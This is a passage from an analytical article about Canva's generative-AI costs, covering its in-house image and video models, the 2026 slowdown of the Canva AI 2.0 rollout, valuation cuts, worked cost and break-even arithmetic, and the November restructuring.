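| I2V | Image to video | 7 times faster | 17 times cheaper | 5.9% |

Gordon reports the claim as "sevenfold faster and 30-fold cheaper", but none of the three models achieves both. The speed figure is for I2V and the cost figure is for Lucid Origin.

Neither article names the alternatives or explains how Canva measured cost. If Canva compared its own running costs with another company's prices, part of the gap would come from that company's profit and its need to recover research spending, while Canva's own research spending would be left out.

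Speed alone can't explain the whole saving. A model that finishes in a fifth of the time on the same chips should cost about a fifth as much. Lucid Origin supposedly costs a thirtieth as much, so something else must account for the remaining factor of six. Canva may use cheaper chips or process more requests together, or the alternative's price may include a large profit margin.

"Comparable" is doubtful too, at least for Lucid Origin, which ranked 38th of 46 models on Arena in February 2026. If someone needed three attempts to get a usable picture from it and only one from a frontier model, it would be 10 times cheaper per usable picture instead of 30. That is still a big saving, so the general claim that Canva's image models are cheaper to run is believable even if the exact multiples aren't.

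### The August slowdown

Canva AI 2.0 drew more demand than Canva could afford to serve. In *AI was supposed to power Canva’s next act*, Osmonbekov (2026) quotes an email from Perkins, the chief executive, who wrote that demand had "significantly exceeded" expectations. Canva decided to slow the rollout while it rebuilt the architecture and reduced the cost of each task.

Canva cut its forecast for 2026 revenue growth from 30% to 20%. It had expected the rollout to bring in paying subscribers, according to 董 in *AI应用公司毛利故事遭遇首次"体检"*. Delaying it because of high costs meant fewer new subscriptions. Obrecht had told colleagues that free users cost very little to serve before AI and that the cost then rose sharply.

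The Next Web's *Canva's backers cut $7.1bn from its valuation* gives second-quarter revenue as $921.9 million, up 25.2% on a year earlier but below Canva's internal target. That implies about $736 million in the same quarter of 2025, or roughly $3 billion over a full year. Gordon puts 2025 revenue at $4 billion, but Capital Brief describes a similar sum as annualised revenue at the end of the year, rather than revenue for the whole year. The ten points of lost growth were worth between $300 million and $400 million, depending on which annual figure is right.

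Blackbird and Airtree, two venture capital firms that had backed Canva for years, then cut their valuation of the company by 17%, from $42 billion to $34.9 billion. Canva's own valuation, which sets the price at which employees can sell shares, had fallen 20% over the past year, from $38.9 billion to $31 billion. The Next Web points out that nobody bought or sold the company at these prices. AI costs probably weren't the only cause of the declines. Human Resources Director's *Canva job cuts affect 1,271 roles in first redundancy round* (2026) mentions investors' wider concern that AI would undercut software businesses.

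Canva also had a problem with quality. The Information, a technology news site, cited one person with knowledge of the situation in reporting that more of Canva's users had turned to ChatGPT after OpenAI released a new image model in April that was better at posters and other useful designs. If that is accurate, making Lucid Origin even cheaper wouldn't have helped much, because these users wanted better designs. Craft's planning stage addresses that complaint more directly. OpenAI's model could have made Craft more urgent, but it probably wasn't the original reason for the project unless Canva built Craft in about six months.

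### In-house models that came too late

董, citing The Information's reporting, adds that Canva's in-house image and video models weren't ready in time for the rollout, so it had to use more expensive outside ones. This is puzzling because Canva announced Lucid Origin and I2V as part of the same launch.

Perhaps Canva couldn't run those models for enough people, or found that they weren't good enough for the assistant's work. It may also have been waiting for newer models. Craft is an obvious candidate because it appeared less than three months after the forecast cut. If Craft was one of them, Canva was already counting on it by the spring, and the project probably took much longer than the month Canva gives for its fastest models. That would suggest the project started early, when Canva had fewer people outside Leonardo.Ai's research team who could have built it.

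### Why the two August figures can't be multiplied

Perkins also told Osmonbekov that Canva had reduced its cost per task by nearly 90% since April, and that people using Canva AI were making three times as many designs as with the previous version. The change in Canva's total bill can't be calculated from these figures, because the first is per task and the second counts designs.

That would be a mistake because the figures have different starting points. The fall in cost is measured from the launch of Canva AI 2.0, whereas the rise in designs is measured from the older product. An example with invented costs shows the difference:

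| | Designs | Cost per design | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 100 | 1 cent | $1 |
| Canva AI 2.0 at launch | 300 | 10 cents | $30 |
| Canva AI 2.0 after the savings | 300 | 1 cent | $3 |

Here the bill has fallen by 90% since the launch but is still three times what it was with the previous version, so neither comparison matches the 70% figure.

The example also assumes that each design takes one task. If a typical design now took four, the final bill would be $12. Canva first opened the new version to only one million people, so its total spending could rise again as it gave more people access, even with a much lower cost per task.

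### How much cheaper image models can save

Canva's in-house models may explain only part of the 90% fall. Suppose that every task initially costs the same, and Canva moves a share s of them to models that are k times cheaper. The average cost falls to this fraction of its original level:

s / k + (1 − s)

If Canva moves 80% of tasks to models that are 30 times cheaper, the average cost per task would fall to 0.8 / 30 + 0.2, or about 0.227, of its original level, a 77% drop. Outside models would handle the other fifth of the tasks and account for 88% of the remaining cost.

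Better in-house models would save Canva little more at that point. Even if they cost nothing to run, the total saving would be only 80%. To reach 90%, Canva would have to move 93% of its tasks to in-house models.

The saving is smaller still if the tasks left with outside suppliers are the expensive ones. If each costs three times as much as a task Canva moved, the average cost falls by only 55%. This could easily happen with an assistant, because a language model may have to reread the conversation at every step. If a job takes ten steps and each adds 500 words, the model reads 27,500 words in total, although the final conversation is only 5,000 words long.

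But by the same arithmetic, Canva could save money without training a model. If it redesigned the job to take four steps, the model would read 5,000 words in total, 82% fewer. Software can also store some of the work from earlier steps, or send easy requests to a cheaper model. The Next Web compares Perkins's description of the rebuilt architecture with a system at the accounting firm EY that routes tasks this way. Canva hasn't said how much of its saving came from such changes and how much from its own models.

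### Which models Canva builds

Canva deliberately uses both its own models and other companies' models. Stef Corazza, its head of AI research, described the policy in TechRadar's *Why doesn't Canva just use GPT, Claude, Gemini...?*, an article from the April launch event. If a good third-party model exists, Canva uses it first to find out whether people want the feature. It trains its own model once there is a use for one. By then, the outside model may be too expensive to run for millions of people, and its general-purpose results may no longer be good enough.

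This avoids spending months on a model for a feature nobody uses. Canva also learns how people generate, edit and publish their work, which helps it decide what its own model should do well. A model that does one job can be smaller and cheaper than a general-purpose one.

Canva's new features start on outside models, so Canva is most exposed to outside costs when a new feature suddenly becomes popular. It then needs a replacement model quickly, but training one from scratch can take a long time. This seems to have happened with Canva AI 2.0. Canva could also replace one supplier after another and still never stop using outside models, because each new feature would start on them.

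Canva has applied the policy most fully to visual work. It has models for generating images, changing their style, animating them and laying out designs. It doesn't appear to have announced its own large language model for interpreting requests and writing text.

A request to Canva AI 2.0 can need both kinds. Suppose a shop owner asks for a campaign to sell summer hats. A language model could plan a poster, an email and three social media posts, and write the text for them. The Canva Design Model could arrange the pages, and an image model could make a picture of someone wearing a hat. In the press release published by Agile Brand Guide, Canva describes an "orchestration layer" that chooses and coordinates the tools for jobs like this. Replacing the image model with Craft wouldn't reduce the cost of writing the email.

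It isn't clear which language models Canva AI uses. According to an older OpenAI page, Canva's writing tool, Magic Write, ran on OpenAI's technology, and Magic Design combined that technology with Canva's own design software. Canva may have changed suppliers since then. Capital Brief reports that Canva deepened its partnership with Anthropic in April, but the arrangement puts Canva's design tools inside Anthropic's assistant, Claude, which doesn't show that Canva AI runs on Claude.

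### Craft's price and the remaining image suppliers

Craft gave Canva an in-house alternative to the most capable outside image models, but Canva doesn't seem to have announced plans to stop offering them. In 2024, Canva offered OpenAI's DALL-E and Google's Imagen. The coverage of Craft's launch doesn't mention the removal of either or list the outside image models that remained. posttoday wrote that Canva had "previously" relied on several outside providers, which could mean that Craft had replaced them, but the article doesn't say so directly.

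The launch coverage doesn't give a price for Craft either. Canva offers it to its users and outside developers, who normally pay for each image or for the computing they use. A published price would make the savings easier to judge, because anyone could compare it with prices for other models of similar quality.

Canva's figure of "30 times cheaper" refers to Lucid Origin, not Craft. Craft could well cost more per picture because it runs a planning model before the rendering model, and a square image at its highest resolution has about twice as many pixels as a Full HD image from Lucid Origin.

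Craft-fast and Craft-ultrafast, the distilled versions that Canva is developing, should be cheaper to run. Canva could lower its prices, or keep them the same and give free users more images. It hasn't announced prices for these versions.

久遠 reports that Canva also plans to make Craft available through its MCP server. MCP, or Model Context Protocol, is a standard way for AI assistants to use outside software. Someone could then ask another company's assistant for a poster, and Craft would draw it. The other company would run the language model, and Canva would run only Craft.

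### Whether training pays for itself

A company that owns a model has to pay for training as well as inference. Derek Hernandez, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, compared training to building a truck and inference to its fuel and repairs. A company that buys access to a model pays for some of its training through the price of each request, whereas Canva has to pay the full cost of training its own model in advance. 董 points out that training also takes time, which investors may not be willing to give.

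Whether Canva saves money by running its own lab depends on how many pictures its users make. If the lab costs F dollars a year and each in-house picture saves d dollars, Canva breaks even at F / d pictures a year. Suppose the lab costs $50 million a year, including computing, and a picture costs 0.1 cents to make in-house and 3 cents to buy from a supplier. Canva then saves 2.9 cents per picture and needs about 1.7 billion pictures a year to break even.

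Those costs are invented, but the number of pictures is realistic. Leonardo.Ai alone was making 4.5 million a day in late 2023, or about 1.6 billion a year, and Canva has far more users. Including the purchase price of Leonardo.Ai, roughly US$210 million spread over four years, would add about $53 million a year and double the number of pictures needed, though Canva also got a working business for the money.

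Falling prices are a bigger threat. If the supplier cut its price to 0.5 cents, Canva would save only 0.4 cents per picture and would need 12.5 billion pictures a year. Canva also has to keep spending on new models. Lucid Origin was only 14 months old when Canva launched Craft.

Building image models still looks like a reasonable choice for Canva, because so many people use them and a better one could keep customers from leaving for ChatGPT. The case for training its own frontier language model is much weaker, because that would cost far more and Canva would be competing with companies that can spread the expense over many more uses.

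Figma, another design software company, is in a similar position. According to 董, Figma was paying for the inference behind AI tools that it was still testing and giving away. Osmonbekov reports that Figma's free-cash-flow margin, the share of revenue left as cash after expenses and investment, fell from 27% to 14% in one quarter. Like Canva, Figma is investing in its own models while continuing to use frontier ones.

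### The November restructuring

Less than two weeks after Craft's launch, Canva announced a restructuring that would affect 1,271 people, or 22% of its staff. It would not tell Information Age how many would lose their jobs (*Canva cuts jobs in major restructure affecting 1,200 staff*, 2026). Canva made the announcement on 4 November Sydney time. *Canva exit package praised as tech company announces layoffs* (Greenwood, 2026) gives the date as 3 November, which it still was in the United States.

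Perkins told staff that growth had slowed for the first time in a decade and that small changes wouldn't be enough. Her note referred to "new technology" but didn't mention generative AI directly. Hinchliffe (2026) was more explicit in *Canva's AI reckoning is forcing Melanie Perkins to rethink the company*, blaming both the cost of AI features and people's ability to make visuals with other companies' tools. The headline of The Information's *Canva Lays Off Workers After AI Rollout Problems* also links the November layoffs to the rollout, and the article calls them Canva's first since 2013. But Information Age describes two smaller, earlier rounds. Most of Canva's technical writers lost their jobs in 2025, and over 30 people in finance reportedly lost theirs in 2026, so the November round was more likely the first across the whole company.

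It isn't clear whether the restructuring affected the research lab. Stan reports that Canva is merging its Product, Growth and Platform teams, removing layers of management and folding narrow specialist roles into broader ones. None of these accounts mentions Canva Research, CORE or Leonardo.Ai. If the changes affected every part of the company equally, about 26 of the research division's 120 people would have changed roles, been asked to relocate or lost their jobs. But Canva had good reason to protect the group that makes its cheaper models.

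Relocation could affect researchers even if Canva cuts none of their jobs. The company has staff in 37 countries and wants to base more of its product teams and specialists in Sydney. In January 2025, Leonardo.Ai advertised for a senior researcher to work remotely from China. Canva hasn't said whether people in jobs like that will have to move.
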